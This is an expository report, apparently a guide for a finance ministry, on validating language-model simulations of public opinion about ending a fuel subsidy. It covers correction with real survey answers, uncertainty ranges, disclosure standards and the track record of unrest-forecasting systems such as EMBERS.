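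Further training on past experiments may help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. This brought their best model's predictions 36% closer to the distribution of real answers in studies not used in its training. But Li and Ji's results show why a ministry can't assume that more realistic answers mean more accurate predicted effects.

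### Forecasting effects without simulated people

The strongest evidence in favour of prediction comes from asking language models to forecast study results without simulating anyone. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies and asked for the size of each effect. The models had no internet access, and the results came out after the models' training data ended. The main sample contains 1,459 effects from 36 papers, nearly all of them randomised trials.

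The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations on the 862 effects it was eligible to forecast. For a yes-or-no outcome on which people split evenly, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so the median error was about 2.7 points. The average error was larger, about 4.9 points, because the effects in a few papers were much harder to predict.

Many real effects are small, so a forecaster who always predicted zero would often be close. Vivalt therefore compared the average squared errors:

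| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.040 |
| The average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

Astra's forecasts also exaggerated effects far less than GPT-4's had. When Astra's forecast was 10 points higher, the real effect was about 8.6 points higher on average. Five of the six models also estimated their own uncertainty well. Each model gave a range meant to contain the real result 80% of the time, and the ranges from these five did so 75% to 83% of the time. Wider ranges generally went with larger errors, which would help an official see which forecasts to distrust.

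These results are good enough to change what the ministry should buy. If it wants to know the average effect of a cash payment on support, it can write a study plan describing the payment, outcome, population and date, then ask a strong model for a forecast and a range. Longer study descriptions tended to produce better forecasts. Gong and colleagues similarly found that asking a model for percentages worked better than questioning personas for estimating current opinion.

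The ministry's reform still differs from most of the studies in Vivalt's sample. Economists design trials around one well-defined change and a comparison group, and the sample includes only effects that the finished papers reported clearly enough to match with the plan. About one in ten of the 14,103 questions drafted from the plans reached the final sample. A trial that pays 2,000 households also leaves the rest of the economy unchanged, while ending a fuel subsidy changes bus fares, food prices and the national mood at once.

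### A simulated citizens' panel

Protest and public debate depend on people influencing one another, which forecasts of average effects leave out. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a panel of citizens, give them information from both sides, let them discuss it and survey them again. South Korea held one in 2017 on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) repeated the process with language models in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*.

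They built 498 agents from real survey records, each with a person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the question, read summaries of both sides' arguments, answered again, and then debated for three rounds in groups of six. The table shows the share in favour of resuming construction, leaving out the undecided:

| | Before information | After information | After discussion |
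|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% |
| Range across six models | 28.7–89.0% | 34.0–63.3% | 30.6–49.1% |

The real panel favoured resuming construction throughout, but all six simulations ended with a majority against. A tester who looked only at the middle column could easily miss the problem. After reading the arguments, the GPT-6-luna and Qwen agents were within about four points of the panel, but they got there by moving in the wrong direction. The information made them less favourable to resuming construction and the panel slightly more favourable.

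Much of the apparent persuasion in the debates didn't depend on other agents. Agents answered one another's points and often changed their minds, but when the researchers had the same agents speak without seeing anyone else's contributions, the final shares differed from those after a debate by nine points at most. In a separate test, agents were less likely to accept an argument that came from another participant than the same argument with no source. When the researchers told them the argument was their own earlier statement, 81% to 93% changed sides.

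When asked directly, every model correctly answered that the real panel had recommended resuming construction, so leakage didn't prevent the failure. Leakage doesn't explain the failure either, because giving the plant a fictional name brought no model more than two points closer to the panel.

The test was harsh in some ways, and a richer simulation might do better. The real session lasted three days and included expert presentations and questions, while the agents read short summaries and were each described by only five facts. Jang and colleagues see more promise in using simulated debates to bring out arguments for people to consider, but they had no data to test whether these match the arguments a real public would raise. The ministry could read such a debate to prepare for a meeting with the drivers' union, but it shouldn't use the agents' final vote to predict how the meeting will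 go.

### Simulations of particular policies

Researchers have also simulated reactions to specific policies, and what they checked the results against varies a great deal.

Koaik and colleagues made the most direct check by comparing their simulation of pandemic rules in the United Arab Emirates with Google's records of where people went. Across six kinds of places, the simulation's average error was 25.8 percentage points, compared with 32.5 for a conventional statistical model. This advantage came entirely from workplaces, where the conventional model was off by 70 points and the simulation by 8. Without workplaces, the simulation's average error was 29.4 points and the conventional model's was 24.9. The simulation was worse for grocery shops, public transport and time at home, which depend more on routine. It also used only ten personas and ten dates, so the results are weak evidence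 for any general claim about simulating policy.

*Cross-Cultural Simulation of Citizen Emotional Responses to Bureaucratic Red Tape* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models could reproduce people's emotional reactions to pointless delays and paperwork. In earlier experiments in Germany, Hong Kong and mainland China, researchers had filmed people dealing with such red tape, and software had estimated their emotions from their facial expressions. When two of the models were given descriptions of German culture and matching personas, their top three emotions were the same as in the German experiment: anger, frustration and confusion. For mainland China, fear was among the top three in the experiment but not in any model's results. The study used only one scenario, set in a university, and an angry expression doesn't show whether the person will complain, give up or vote differently.

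A Dutch study, *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agents* (Xia, Horian and colleagues, 2026), simulated how 1,068 tenants felt about the benefits and burdens of energy-saving renovations, such as warmer homes, higher rents and having to move out temporarily. The check was even less direct, because the study compared the simulated answers with the tenants' survey answers, not with whether anyone later agreed to a renovation. Adding each tenant's likely worries and motives to the persona clearly improved the results, but the best model still gave the exact answer only 37% of the time. Answering "neutral" every time would have been right 36% of the time. The models were least accurate on the strongest answers, which came from the tenants most likely to refuse or welcome the work.

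Torkayesh, Offermann and colleagues (2026), in *From Survey Personas to LLM Agents*, simulated how German opinion might develop on ending sales of new combustion-engine cars. They gave 514 agents the starting opinions of real survey participants and ran the simulation for 16 quarters, from early 2025 to the end of 2028. Even in a version with no outside events, where agents saw only the level of support in their state and the country, they drifted toward the strongest level of support. The drift also depended on whether the prompt was in German or English, which is hard to explain by anything about German voters. Nobody can yet check the results for most of the period against real opinion, so a government that used them now would be relying on how plausible they seem.

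None of these tests measures anything close to what the ministry wants to know. A better test would simulate a country that has already cut its fuel subsidy, using only what officials there knew before the cut, and compare the predictions with later fuel sales, bus use and protests. The cut should be more recent than the model's training data, so that the model can't have learned the outcome in training.

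### Why a good record may not carry over

A simulation that passed such a test could still fail on the next policy, for example because that policy makes a much larger change. If past price rises of 10% reduced petrol sales by 2%, doubling the price would not necessarily reduce them by 20%. People who paid 10% more might be unable to pay twice as much, and could give up their cars, buy smuggled fuel or strike. Data on small increases cannot show the price at which they would start to do so.

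People's reactions to a policy also change with their circumstances. A cash payment that won support when prices were steady might seem like an insult after food prices have doubled. In a crisis, circumstances can change within days, but the model's training text describes how people behaved before it. Bickley warns that the gap between simulated and real opinion may be especially important for emerging issues, fast-moving events and groups that are poorly represented in online text. A fuel reform could involve all three, including poorly represented groups such as minibus drivers, many of whom rarely write about their lives online.

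The public may also learn of the forecast. If newspapers report that the ministry's simulation predicts drivers will accept the reform, the drivers' union has a reason to prove it wrong.

An analyst can check whether the simulation's errors grow as cases become less familiar, even without knowing every way in which the next policy will differ from the last. The tests might start with small price rises, then move to large ones, then to a reform in another country. If the error rises from 2 points to 5 to 12, the ministry should expect an error of at least 12 points on its own reform.

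### The policy that nobody tried

Suppose the simulation predicts that petrol sales will fall by 6% if the subsidy ends at once and by 2% if the ministry phases it out. The ministry ends it at once, and sales fall by 6%. This matches the first prediction, but nobody can check the second, and the minister chose between the options because of the difference between the two predictions. The same problem affects Koaik and colleagues' estimate that 73% of people would have stayed at home under looser rules on 15 April 2020, compared with 93% under the actual ones. No record of movements can confirm the 73%, because the looser rules were not in force.

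The reform may not have caused the whole 6% fall in sales. If a recession began in the same month, sales might have fallen by 4% anyway, and the reform would have caused only the other 2%.

A bad simulation can also look reliable because nobody sees what would have happened under the policies a government rejected. Suppose a government considers ten reforms, and its simulation predicts riots after four of them. The government drops those four and carries out the other six, and no riots follow. The simulation seems to have been right six times out of six. But the four rejected reforms might not have caused riots either, in which case the warnings were wrong and the country missed out on four good policies. Officials should keep the predictions for rejected options and compare them with what happened in other countries or regions that tried something similar.

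The ministry can test parts of the reform with randomized experiments. It can't end the subsidy for a random half of motorists, because the other half would resell them cheap fuel, but it could start the cash payments a month early in randomly chosen districts. It can also build an experiment into the survey it has already ordered, by describing the reform with the payment to a random half of the respondents and without it to the others. Li and Ji recommend small studies of this kind when no earlier experiment can serve as a check.

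Such an experiment needs more people than an ordinary survey does. With 1,000 respondents and opinion evenly split, the typical chance error in the overall level of support is 1.6 points. For the difference between two halves of 500, it is

√(0.25/500 + 0.25/500) ≈ 0.032

or 3.2 points. An effect of 6 points would only just stand out from chance. Reducing the error to 1.6 points takes 4,000 respondents. The experiment also measures what people say about a reform they have only read about, so it can check a prediction about support but not one about petrol sales or strikes.

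### Whether experts do any better

A seller of simulations could fairly reply that officials and experts also predict reactions badly, and that nobody asks them for a validation study. Direct comparisons support part of this reply. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) compared forecasts for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the results was 0.89 for GPT-4's forecasts and 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts. For the older GPT-3.5 it was only 0.07, so a ministry can't assume that one model will do well because another did.

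Ashokkumar and colleagues also found that GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts and, in the megastudies, pooled expert forecasts. Pooling usually improves forecasts because individual mistakes partly cancel out. Four officials deciding overnight don't have that benefit, so a good model may well beat them at predicting which of several messages will work best. Vivalt similarly argues that where no trial exists, a model's forecast only has to be better than the human guess it would replace.

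All of these comparisons concern experiments, in which researchers defined the treatment and outcome in advance and all the forecasters read the same description. None tested how well officials predict the effects of a national reform. Officials may know things that no prompt includes, such as how much money the drivers' union has in its strike fund. They may also have a stake in the answer, unlike experts forecasting someone else's experiment.

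Ashokkumar and colleagues got more accurate predictions by combining human and machine forecasts than from either alone. Before the subsidy ends, the ministry could ask a few officials, some outside economists and a language model to write down how far support, petrol sales and bus use will change, with a range for each. This would cost almost nothing, and after several reforms the ministry would know whose forecasts to trust.

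## Correcting simulated results and stating their uncertainty

Suppose the simulation estimates 62% support for ending the fuel subsidy if poor households get a cash payment. Before that number goes into a briefing, the analysts have to decide how far to trust it. They can argue that the simulation's past results were close enough to real people's answers, or they can use real people's answers to correct the estimate. Hullman and colleagues find that these two approaches rest on very different assumptions.

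### Arguing that the simulation is close enough

Some analysts justify relying on a simulation by showing that its answers are close to real people's. They compare the two on some questions, then use the simulation alone on others. This is safe only if there is no leakage, meaning the model didn't see the test questions in training.

The simulation's errors must also be unrelated to whatever the analysts are studying, and high accuracy doesn't guarantee this. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model's labels were right 90% of the time, but a statistical estimate based on them was off by about 30%. The estimate's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time, instead of 95%. To confirm that the errors are harmless, analysts would need the real answers, which would make the simulation unnecessary.

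Counting only past successes can also miss false positives. Language models have reproduced most of the main effects in published psychology experiments, but in the same comparison they produced statistically significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human study had found none. A ministry that tested eight compensation schemes on such a model might conclude that nearly all of them change people's minds.

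Testing a random sample of questions can make the argument from closeness more rigorous. Suppose the ministry lists 200 questions it may want to ask over the next year and puts 40 of them, chosen at random, to real people. The analysts use 20 of the 40 to find the best prompt and the other 20 to measure the error. Because the 40 were chosen at random, that error is a fair estimate for the 160 questions they didn't ask, even if the model has memorised some of the answers. The estimate doesn't apply to questions that weren't on the list.

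Hullman and colleagues consider the argument from closeness useful for exploratory work, such as choosing which designs to test on people. They prefer correcting the simulated results when someone will act on the conclusions.

### Correcting the simulation with real answers

Correction doesn't require the simulation to be accurate. The analysts measure how wrong it is on a small group of real people and remove that error from the large simulated result:

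1. They ask 400 randomly chosen people whether they would support the reform, and 51% say yes.
2. They write a persona for each of the 400 from the person's age, region, schooling and occupation. The model answers as these personas, without seeing the real answers, and 60% say yes.
3. The model answers as 10,000 more personas drawn from the same population, and 62% say yes.
4. On the 400 people whose real answers are known, the model was 9 points too high. The analysts subtract 9 from 62.

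The corrected estimate is

62 − (60 − 51) = 53%

The same sum can be written as 51 + (62 − 60). The overall level of support that the simulation estimates cancels out, so it contributes only the two-point difference between its figures for the 10,000 and for the 400. That difference suggests that the 400 happened to include slightly too many of the kinds of people who oppose the reform.

The method depends on three assumptions. The 400 people and the 10,000 personas must come from the same population, or the analysts must be able to weight one group to match the other. The model must not have learned from the 400 answers, so analysts who used them to improve the prompt need a fresh sample to measure the error. The same version of the model must produce the answers for both groups. If the supplier updates it between the two runs and the new version gives figures four points higher, the analysts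 will subtract 9 from 66 and report 57%, which is four points too high.

Correction also requires reliable real answers. If the people who agree to be interviewed view the government more favorably than those who don't, the corrected estimate will be too favorable. For rare events such as riots, there are usually too few real outcomes to correct the simulated results.

### When correction makes the estimate worse

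When opinion splits about evenly, a single answer has a variance of 0.25, so the 400 real answers alone have a standard error, or typical chance error, of √(0.25/400), which is 2.5 percentage points.

The corrected estimate has two sources of chance error, the 10,000 simulated answers and the measured gap of 9 points. If r is the correlation between the model's answer and the real person's, the standard error is

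√(0.25/10,000 + 0.5 × (1 − r)/400)

With a correlation of 0.2, the standard error is 3.2 points, which is larger than it would be without the simulation. The model would agree with the real person only about 60% of the time, so the gap between them is hard to measure with 400 people and could easily be anywhere from 3 to 15 points. With a correlation of 0.8, the two would agree about 90% of the time and the standard error would fall to 1.7 points. The simple correction helps only if the correlation is above roughly 0.5.

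A weighted version avoids most of this loss by using only part of the simulation's contribution:

51 + w × (62 − 60)

The weight w is close to zero when the model predicts people badly and approaches one when it predicts them well. The best value here is r divided by 1.04, where 0.04 is 400/10,000. The last column of the table gives the number of real interviews that would give the same precision.

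| Method | Correlation | Estimate | Standard error | Equivalent interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers alone | – | 51% | 2.5 | 400 |
| Simple correction | 0.2 | 53% | 3.2 | 244 |
| Simple correction | 0.8 | 53% | 1.7 | 909 |
| Weighted correction | 0.2 | 51.4% | 2.5 | 416 |
| Weighted correction | 0.8 | 52.5% | 1.6 | 1,040 |

The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested had an average correlation of 0.20 with the people they copied. At that correlation, 10,000 simulated people are worth 16 interviews, which saves the ministry $80 if an online interview costs $5.

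### What researchers have gained from correction

The published gains are about this small. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of generating answers with four language models. They estimated Americans' average calorie intake and average answers to two Pew questions, one about living standards and one about the Supreme Court, and corrected each estimate using 100 real answers.

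| | Average error, as a share of the true value | Change in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation alone | 35% to 86% | – |
| Simple correction | 7% to 19% | 32% to 43% smaller |
| Weighted correction | 2.8% to 5.4% | 1.3% to 6.9% larger |

Effective sample size is the number of real answers that would give the same precision as the corrected estimate. With 100 real answers, the simple correction gave an effective sample size of only 57 to 68. The weighted correction gave 101 to 107 on average and 114 in the best case. Without any correction, all four methods did worse on average than a crude baseline, which used people's answers from the previous day for diet and random answers for the other two questions. The baseline's average error was 24%.

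The fall from 86% to a few percent was due mostly to the 100 real people rather than the simulation, because a random sample of people has no systematic error. The method worked largely by giving the simulation little weight, on average 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court.

Simulated responses have added little precision even with larger samples. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Broska and colleagues that combined 10,000 real decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The combined estimate was at most as precise as one from 11,275 real decisions alone.

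Stronger models may predict people better than the small ones Krsteski and colleagues used, but people with the same recorded traits can still differ widely. In *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, Gligorić gives the example of white American women aged 66 to 70 who weigh 60 to 70 kilograms and follow no special diet. Their intake on a given day ranged from about 500 to 2,500 calories. No model given only that description can tell these women apart, and a ministry that knows only a driver's age, district and schooling faces the same limit.

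A correction for the whole country can also make the figure for one group less accurate. When Krsteski and colleagues applied a single correction to the diet data, the error fell for six of the seven groups they checked but rose for women, from 4.6% to 7.3%. Suppose the simulation overstates national support for the fuel reform by 9 points but understates minibus drivers' support by 5. Subtracting 9 points from the drivers' figure would leave it 14 points too low. To correct that figure, the analysts need real answers from drivers, but a random sample of 400 adults might include only three.

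The model may be more useful for deciding whom to interview. Gligorić suggests concentrating interviews where the model is least confident. The ministry could interview more people in districts where the model's predictions are close to even, as long as the analysts record each person's chance of selection and weight the answers accordingly.

Correction is most likely to be worthwhile when interviews are expensive and the model already predicts individual answers well. It also works for treatment effects if real people answer both versions of the question. For this survey, the analysts should calculate the correlation first. If it is near 0.2, they can report the 51% and leave the simulation out of the estimate.

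### What a margin of error leaves out

Often the analysts will have no real answers to use for a correction, for example when they want to know how people would react after the announcement. They might then be tempted to put a margin of error on the simulated figure, which would be plus or minus one point for 10,000 personas. That covers only chance and leaves out at least five other reasons why the figure could be wrong:

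- Another language model might give a different answer.
- Another wording of the prompt might give a different answer from the same model.
- The supplier might change the model without telling anyone.
- The personas might leave out part of the population.
- The situation might differ from anything in the model's training text.

Analysts can measure the effects of the model, the wording and updates by rerunning the simulation. For the model and the wording, they could write three versions of the prompt that ought to mean the same thing and give each to three models:

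| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62% | 58% | 66% |
| Model B | 49% | 55% | 52% |
| Model C | 70% | 64% | 67% |

In this invented example, changing the wording moves a model's result by 6 to 8 points, and changing the model moves it by 9 to 21 points. The briefing should give the whole range, 49% to 70%, instead of 62% plus or minus one. The analysts should choose the nine versions before running any of them, so that they can't pick the ones that give the result they want.

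The analysts can vary the procedure as well as the order of the facts in each persona. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) mentions several choices that can change the results, including whether the model sees one question at a time and whether it may answer "don't know". The report comes from a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for American pollsters.

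If the ministry is using the simulation to shorten its list of compensation schemes, the ranking matters more than the percentages. It is reasonable to drop a scheme that comes last in all nine runs. If another scheme moves between second and seventh place, the ministry can't tell from the simulation whether it belongs on the shortlist.

To detect updates to the model, the analysts need a fixed set of test prompts, perhaps 500 personas answering five questions unrelated to current events. They run the set twice on the first day to see how much the results vary by chance, then again on the last day and whenever someone wants to reuse the simulation. If the results usually differ by one point but a later run differs by six, the model has probably changed. Rothschild and colleagues recommend repeated tests like these because suppliers retrain and adjust their models without notice. A department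 can also run an open model on its own computers, where nobody else can update it, though that model may be less capable.

Agreement between reruns doesn't prove that a result is right, because different models can make the same mistake, as all six did in Jang and colleagues' simulated citizens' panel.

These choices matter much less when analysts correct the results with real answers. If they corrected each of the nine results with the same 400 interviews, all nine would probably end up near 51%, because the correction cancels each model's own estimate of the overall level.

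Reruns can't show the effect of people who are missing from the simulation, but simple arithmetic can give a rough range. Suppose 15% of adults have no internet access, and neither the online survey nor the personas represent them. If 51% of everyone else supports the reform, and between 30% and 80% of the missing group does, national support is between 48% and 55%. The analysts should explain how they chose the 30% and 80%, since both are guesses.

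A simulation's error is hardest to estimate in a new situation. The best guide is how far the simulation missed on similar past questions. If it was off by 11 points on average, as Verasight's was on the federal budget, the analysts should state that next to the 62% in the briefing. When no similar question exists, they should write that they don't know how large the error could be.

### A disclosure for the fuel-subsidy request

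All of this has to reach the minister in a form that someone will read. For the example used here, a short disclosure at the front of the briefing might look like this:

1. A language model generated the simulated answers in this briefing. They are not a poll or a survey.
2. The finance ministry paid for the work, and its analysts carried it out. A statistician who took no part in the simulation checked the method and a sample of the answers.
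3. The ministry may use the simulated answers to shorten its list of compensation schemes. It should not use them to estimate support, forecast protests or replace talks with the drivers' union.
4. Model A answered on 3 to 5 March as personas matched to the census by age, region, schooling and occupation. The annex gives the model's full name and version, its settings and every prompt.
5. The ministry put the same question to 400 real adults from an online panel that people choose to join, and 51% supported the reform. Because the sample was not random, the ministry gives no margin of error, and the true figure could differ by more than chance would explain.
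6. For the same 400 people, the model predicted 60%, which was 9 points too high. The briefing uses the 51%.
7. Three models and three wordings gave results from 49% to 70%. Test prompts showed no sign that the models changed during the work.
8. About 15% of adults have no internet access, and nobody has checked the simulation for them. The panel included only three minibus drivers, too few to check the results for drivers.
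9. The model says "don't know" less often than real people do, and its answers within each group are too alike.
10. All the answers, real and simulated, date from before the announcement. Nobody should rely on them after the announcement or after 31 March, whichever comes first.

The disclosure omits the number of personas the model played. Rothschild and colleagues advise against reporting the number of AI instances because it indicates little about the quality of the data. An official who saw "10,000" next to "400" might easily trust the wrong figure.

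### Checking the disclosure against professional rules

AAPOR's members amended their rules on AI in June 2026. Under AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), only human beings count as participants or respondents, and researchers should not use words such as "poll" and "survey" for AI-generated data. Line 1 follows this rule. Researchers must also disclose what the AI did, whether and how people checked its output, and how many humans answered. They must do this when they deliver results to a client as well as when they publish them, so a supplier must make the disclosure even if the briefing is confidential.

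The task force's sample wording for synthetic results states that "a margin of error cannot be produced from synthetic responses." For samples of real people who weren't chosen at random, AAPOR allows researchers to report a measure of precision only if they explain in detail the statistical model behind it. The ministry's 400 people chose to join an online panel, so line 5 doesn't include "plus or minus five points". The standard errors calculated earlier assumed a random sample.

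The ten lines don't meet AAPOR's requirements by themselves. The checklist in AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) also requires researchers to give the exact wording of the questions, the languages offered, any payment to participants, the weighting method and the steps taken to check data quality. These details can go in the annex. But the checklist doesn't require the results of reruns. A supplier could complete every item without mentioning that another model had given an answer 13 points lower, so the ministry should put line 7 in the contract.

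Outside the United States, the main code comes from Esomar, a global association of market and opinion researchers, and the International Chamber of Commerce. Researchers who follow ICC/Esomar (2025) must tell the client when they use synthetic data or personas and how much human oversight there was. They must also be open about gaps in the population and any known or suspected biases (lines 8 and 9). If the ministry, as the client, publishes the findings, it shares responsibility for disclosing any significant role AI played and for not selecting only the results it likes. Before publishing, it can ask for an independent check of how the supplier collected and prepared the data.

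Both codes concern research about people's opinions. The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025) is the British guidance for analysis inside government. Its current edition adds advice on AI and other "black box" models, whose inner workings users can't see or easily understand. It requires someone other than the analyst to do some checking of every analysis, and more when the method is new or the analysis would affect the public. A simulated population for a fuel reform meets both conditions. If the ministry runs out of time for proper checks, it should say so in the briefing.

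The guidance also calls for an assumptions log, which the ten lines don't include. For each assumption, the log lists who made it, who approved it, when and why, how reliable it is and how much it affects the result. One entry might show that the personas know about the cash payment because a sentence in the prompt mentions it, that the lead analyst made this assumption on 2 March, and that removing the sentence lowers support by 12 points. This entry would probably be more useful to the minister than any margin of error, because many real people won't have heard of the payment on the day the price goes up.

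Under the British guidance, a department that buys a simulation from a company remains accountable for meeting the same quality standards. If the supplier won't reveal its prompts or the version of its model, the analysts can't complete line 4 and may be unable to do the reruns for line 7. Rothschild and colleagues advise researchers in this position to state what they don't know and why. Because the decision about fuel prices affects almost every household, the ministry would do better to settle what the supplier will disclose before it signs the contract.

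## The record of computer forecasts of unrest

Under the sample disclosure, the minister should not use the simulated answers to forecast protests. Governments have paid for computer forecasts of unrest since the 1960s, so a supplier might call this too cautious, but most of those systems extrapolate from records of past events and do not simulate people. Their results show how predictable unrest is, and how well a simulated population would have to forecast it to be worth buying.

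Any forecast also has to be measured against the simple rule of predicting no change. Suppose 10 of a country's 100 districts have protests in March, and in April the protests end in one of them and begin in one new district. A forecaster who reused the March map for April would be right about 98 districts. The rule is hard to beat on average because most places stay as they were, but it can never predict a first outbreak.

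### Simulmatics

The Simulmatics Corporation's method was closer to today's silicon samples than most later work was. Ed Greenfield, a New York advertising man, founded the company in 1959, and it worked for the Democrats during John F. Kennedy's 1960 presidential campaign. Its researchers used old opinion polls to sort voters into 480 types, then calculated how each type would vote if a subject such as Kennedy's Catholic faith became more important. They later reported a correlation of 0.82 between the simulated results and Kennedy's actual vote in states outside the South. The simulation therefore ranked those states well, though it may have got his share of the vote wrong.

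Simulmatics later worked on propaganda and psychological warfare in Vietnam. After the riots in American cities in the summer of 1967, it worked for the Kerner Commission, the official inquiry into their causes, and also tried to find a way to predict urban riots. There appears to be no published accuracy score for any riot forecast from this work. The company's election simulation had drawn on years of polls about how people meant to vote, but pollsters had no comparable record of whether people meant to riot. Simulmatics closed in 1970 after bad publicity and financial trouble.

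### Ranking countries by risk

Later forecasters mostly stopped simulating people and looked for warning signs in data about countries. The CIA funded the Political Instability Task Force, a group of researchers who studied civil wars, genocides and sudden losses of democracy or state authority. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues describe the group's best-known model, which estimates the risk of such an event two years ahead, in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*. The model uses only four facts about a country: its type of political regime, its infant mortality, whether at least four of its neighbours have armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminates against a minority. The riskiest regimes, partial democracies with bitterly opposed factions, had odds of instability more than 30 times those of full autocracies.

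The researchers tested the model by ranking the world's stable countries for each year from 1995 to 2004. They counted the top fifth as warnings:

| | Instability began | Country stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Top fifth by estimated risk | 18 | 233 |
| All others | 3 | 992 |

The model's recall, the share of outbreaks preceded by a warning, was 18 out of 21, or 86%. Its precision, the share of warnings that came true, was 18 out of 251, or 7%. The ranking still contained a lot of information, since instability was about 24 times as likely in a country in the top fifth as in one ranked lower.

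Because all the countries in the test were stable at the start, the simple rule predicts that they will all stay stable. That prediction would have been right in 98% of cases, compared with 81% for the model, but it would have missed all 21 outbreaks. An official can therefore learn almost nothing about a forecast of rare events from its overall accuracy alone.

The test was also easier than a real forecast because the researchers had chosen the four factors using records up to 2003, although they calculated the weight of each factor from earlier data only. In *The Future is a Moving Target* (2019), Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues reassessed the model and found that its predictive power had peaked in exactly the period of the original test. It performed relatively poorly in more recent years, only partly because of the Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies. Models of nonviolent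 uprisings and armed conflict had similar problems. Bowlsby and colleagues concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

Another drawback for the finance ministry is that the model would give the same risk with the reform as without it, because none of the four facts it uses would change on the day the fuel subsidy ended.

The US military funded a more detailed system, the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS). Software turned news reports into a record of events, and models used such data to forecast domestic political crises, international crises, ethnic or religious violence, insurgencies and rebellions. Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *EMBERS at 4 years*, note that these forecasts typically covered a whole country for a whole month. Insurgencies and rebellions often last for years, so a forecaster who repeated last month's answer would usually have been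 right too. To judge ICEWS fairly, an official would need its score for the months when trouble started or stopped, but no independent tester seems to have published such scores.

### How EMBERS built a warning

EMBERS is the most useful case for the ministry because it forecast protests in particular cities on particular days, and an outside organisation scored it every month. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded it under a programme called Open Source Indicators. A team led by Virginia Tech ran it from November 2012 in ten Latin American countries, including Brazil, Mexico and Venezuela. Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues (2014), in *'Beating the news' with EMBERS*, describe how it produced about 40 warnings a day without human help:

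1. It collected public data such as tweets, news articles, blogs, Facebook event pages and exchange rates.
2. Software identified the places, people and dates in each text. If a union announced a meeting for "tomorrow", for example, the software worked out the date.
3. Five separate models searched the data for signs of a coming protest.
4. Another program merged duplicates, filled in missing details and dropped warnings that seemed likely to be poor.
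5. EMBERS emailed each remaining warning to the scorers. It gave a date, a city, a reason, the group expected to protest and a probability.

The planned protest model searched for announcements by looking for phrases such as "plan to strike" in the same sentence as a future date. It excluded tweets shared fewer than 20 times. A second model started with general words such as "protest" and "march" and added words that appeared alongside them. It picked up Venezuelan protests about a shortage of toilet paper, a topic programmers would not have listed in advance. A third combined counts of protest-related words with economic and other data, and a fourth tracked how topics spread on Twitter.

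The fifth, the baseline model, used no current signals. It predicted a repeat of any combination of city, group, reason and weekday that had occurred at least twice in the past three months.

### How MITRE scored the warnings

MITRE, a nonprofit research contractor, had analysts read newspapers and list the protests that had taken place. A program then paired warnings with protests. Each warning could match only one protest, which had to be in the predicted country and within seven days of the predicted date. A stricter version also required the predicted and actual locations to be within 300 kilometres of each other.

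Each matched warning received up to one point each for its date, its place, the type of event and the group involved. Suppose the warning was for a riot by workers over fuel prices in the capital on the 10th, but workers instead protested peacefully over fuel prices on the 12th in a city 150 kilometres away. Under the distance-based version of the scoring, the warning would get 0.71 for the date, 0.66 for the place, 0.67 for the type of event and 1 for the group. The total is just over 3 out of 4, which met IARPA's target for the first year. A police chief who relied on this warning would still have sent officers to the wrong city two days early, prepared for a riot rather than a peaceful protest.

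MITRE measured lead time from the warning to the day a newspaper reported the protest, not the day it happened. If people marched on Monday and a newspaper reported it on Wednesday, a warning sent on Tuesday could count as one day early.

Muthiah and colleagues, who worked on EMBERS, give these results:

| Measure | Target after 12 months | Result | Target after 36 months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
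| Average lead time, in days | 1 | 3.9 | 7 | 9.8 |
| Average quality, out of 4 | 3.0 | 2.57 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Precision | 50% | 59% | 80% | 87% |
| Recall | 50% | 80% | 80% | 79% |

The ten countries together had hundreds of protests a month, and a warning could match any protest in the same country that week, which makes the 87% precision less impressive. Precision and recall also varied a lot between countries. In one month that Ramakrishnan and colleagues examined, EMBERS warned of every listed protest in Brazil, but only 45% of its warnings there came true. In Paraguay, every warning came true, but EMBERS missed 35% of the protests.

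A comparison with the simple rule is more informative than these percentages. In the same month, the baseline model's warnings scored 3.0 for quality, which was higher than the planned protest model's (2.76) and matched or beat every other single model's. All five models together scored 3.11. The researchers also built a separate comparison model that issued warnings at the rate of the past three months. EMBERS scored about 0.4 points higher than this model under the loose matching rule and one point higher under the strict one, so most of its advantage came from finding the right place. In 2013, EMBERS produced almost twice as many warnings that were right in every detail.

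In fairly normal months, such as November 2013, the comparison model did about as well as EMBERS, but during major uprisings EMBERS was ahead by nearly half a point. EMBERS also had higher recall for events that a statistical test marked as surprising, such as Venezuela's student protests in 2014. This is good evidence that a computer system can improve on the simple rule when it matters most, at least once people have begun to organise.

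### What EMBERS caught and missed

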